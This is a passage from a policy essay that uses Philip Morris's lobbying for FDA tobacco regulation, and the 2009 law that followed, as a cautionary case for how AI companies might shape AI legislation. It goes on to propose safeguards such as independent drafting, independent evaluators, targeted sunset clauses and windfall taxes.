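In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005), McDaniel and Malone looked for the company's reasons in about 3,000 internal documents, mostly from 2000 and 2001, which a legal settlement had made public. The company had tested possible explanations on 12 focus groups, who found business reasons more believable than moral ones, so its public statements stressed stability and predictability. In private, a senior executive told the board that regulation would help people see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate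 company. In a poll the company commissioned, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of it fell from 50% to 35% when they knew it supported FDA regulation.

Philip Morris also thought some regulation was inevitable, and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder law than a later Democratic Congress would. It gave members of Congress text for their bills. Its chief lobbyist told a senator's staff that the company would do everything it could to kill any bill that ended certain federal limits on state law. Those limits also protected the company from some lawsuits. The company endorsed the law that Congress passed in 2009, which gave it only part of what it had wanted.

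| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted in 2000–01 | The law of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | No power to remove it all | The FDA may reduce it, but not to zero |
| Warnings | Text only, on a quarter of the pack | Large pictures on the front and back |
| Words such as "light" | Keep them | Banned them |
| Lower-risk products | Judge them by the benefit to individual smokers | Judge them by the effect on the whole population |
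| State law | Keep the federal limits on it | States may restrict advertising, but not set product standards |

Health campaigners disagreed about whether this was a good bargain. Supporters of an earlier version argued that it would "protect kids and save lives" by restricting advertising and making tobacco less harmful (Givel, 2005). Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, accepted that the law had many strengths but thought it favoured Philip Morris. The law exempted products already on sale in February 2007 from approval, which suits a market leader. Competitors nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after the company's main brand. The FDA also had to consider whether each new standard was technically achievable and whether it would encourage smuggling, and Glantz and colleagues expected years of lawsuits over such conditions.

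Their strongest argument is that campaigners negotiated the main terms when they expected Republicans to stay in power, and did not reopen them after the Democrats won in 2008. This is like accepting the weak rule in the earlier example because *p* was 20%, then keeping to it after *p* had risen to 60%. Supporters could reply that nobody knew what *p* was, and that another failure would have left the FDA with no authority.

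The results since then support both sides. The law ended the "light" label and gave the FDA powers it had sought for years. But tobacco companies' lawsuits kept the picture warnings off packs for more than a decade, the FDA did not propose a limit on nicotine until January 2025, and menthol cigarettes, which the law exempted from its ban on flavours, stayed on sale. Smoking has fallen greatly, but it was already falling before 2009, and taxes and smoking bans also reduced it, so nobody can say exactly how much the law contributed.

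Philip Morris certainly tried to benefit from gratitude for its support of regulation. A bill backed by both the company and the main health charities failed in 2004. One of its executives then said publicly that the company had "partnered" with the charities, and they wrote to demand that it stop saying so. When the government sued the industry for fraud, Philip Morris also cited its support for regulation in court as proof that it had changed. A judge found against the tobacco companies in 2006. The 2009 law still gave the industry three non-voting seats on the FDA's tobacco advisory committee.

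FDA regulation might also lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. In the company's own poll, 63% of the public thought it would, according to UCSF (2005), the university where McDaniel and Malone worked. Malone concluded that health groups should be cautious about any bill "palatable to the world's largest tobacco company". McDaniel and Malone could not explain why the company accepted stricter terms in 2004, because they had almost no documents from after 2002. They suspected that it knew the bill would fail. But the company also endorsed the law that passed five years later, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

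A rule's effects deserve more attention than its list of supporters. In 1970, for example, health campaigners and tobacco companies both backed a law that took cigarette advertisements off television and radio. According to Glantz and colleagues, the campaigners were wrong to support it. Broadcasters had been required to carry free anti-smoking messages to balance the advertisements, and these messages influenced people more than the advertisements did. The ban ended this requirement, and the companies moved their marketing elsewhere.

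AI companies differ from tobacco companies because they could in principle sell a safe product. Cigarettes kill as many as half of their long-term users, so a cigarette maker can't both keep its customers and make them safe. The most useful part of the comparison is how Philip Morris worked. It supplied text for the rules, chose the conditions it could accept, and called anyone who wanted more an extremist.

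### Safeguards that do not depend on motive

Legislators can reduce these dangers without finding out executives' true motives. The first draft is the best place to begin. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the period before a proposal exists may matter most, because that is when people decide how to frame the law.

California tried independent drafting after the governor vetoed SB 1047. He asked three academic leaders for advice, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* with them. They published a draft, took outside comments, and set out principles without endorsing a bill. Legislators then drew on the principles for SB 53. This process is close to what Noah wanted when he warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Industry can still influence it, because AI researchers often depend on companies for money and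 computing power, a problem the experts raised in 10 of the 17 interviews. Drafters can at least disclose such ties, and a legislature can publish any text that a company supplies, whereas Philip Morris tried to hide how much it had done for the bills it preferred.

Exempting small firms from a rule spares them its fixed costs, whether or not the company that called for the rule hoped to burden them. But companies lobby for exemptions too. Two experts mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who took a stake in the AI company Mistral and then pressed for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it. An exemption therefore needs a reason that applies to every firm of the same size and risk. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be able to revise the thresholds over time, and to replace the metric behind them if it stops tracking what the law is meant to control.

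Companies know more than regulators, and outside review helps with this problem. Bommasani and colleagues propose a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish information about their models, protect whistleblowers, and give independent evaluators legal protection when they look for faults. Evaluators also need independence from the companies they examine. Tobacco companies pay fees that fund the FDA's tobacco work, but they do not choose who does it. AI companies could likewise pay a levy to an agency that appoints the evaluators, which would be safer than letting each company hire its own. Drawing on lessons from tobacco and similar industries, Birhane and colleagues recommend binding rules for how officials and companies deal with each other. Such rules would limit what a company could ask for in return for its support.

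A sunset clause makes a law, or part of one, expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This would force a company that benefits from a rule to justify it again with newer evidence. But if a whole safety law expired after five years, companies that had supported it for profit could let it lapse once it became expensive, just by blocking the renewal vote.

It would be better to put the expiry date on the parts that favour companies, such as exemptions and the preemption of state laws, and to keep the protections in force until the legislature repeals them. Under the Montreal Protocol, which did something similar for its protections, governments review the science at least every four years and can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without negotiating a new treaty. DuPont's preference for mild limits in 1986 therefore did little lasting damage.

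If a good rule brings its advocates a windfall, legislators can tax the windfall, as Congress did with CFCs. An AI company that asked for the rule out of concern for the public would have little reason to object to the tax.
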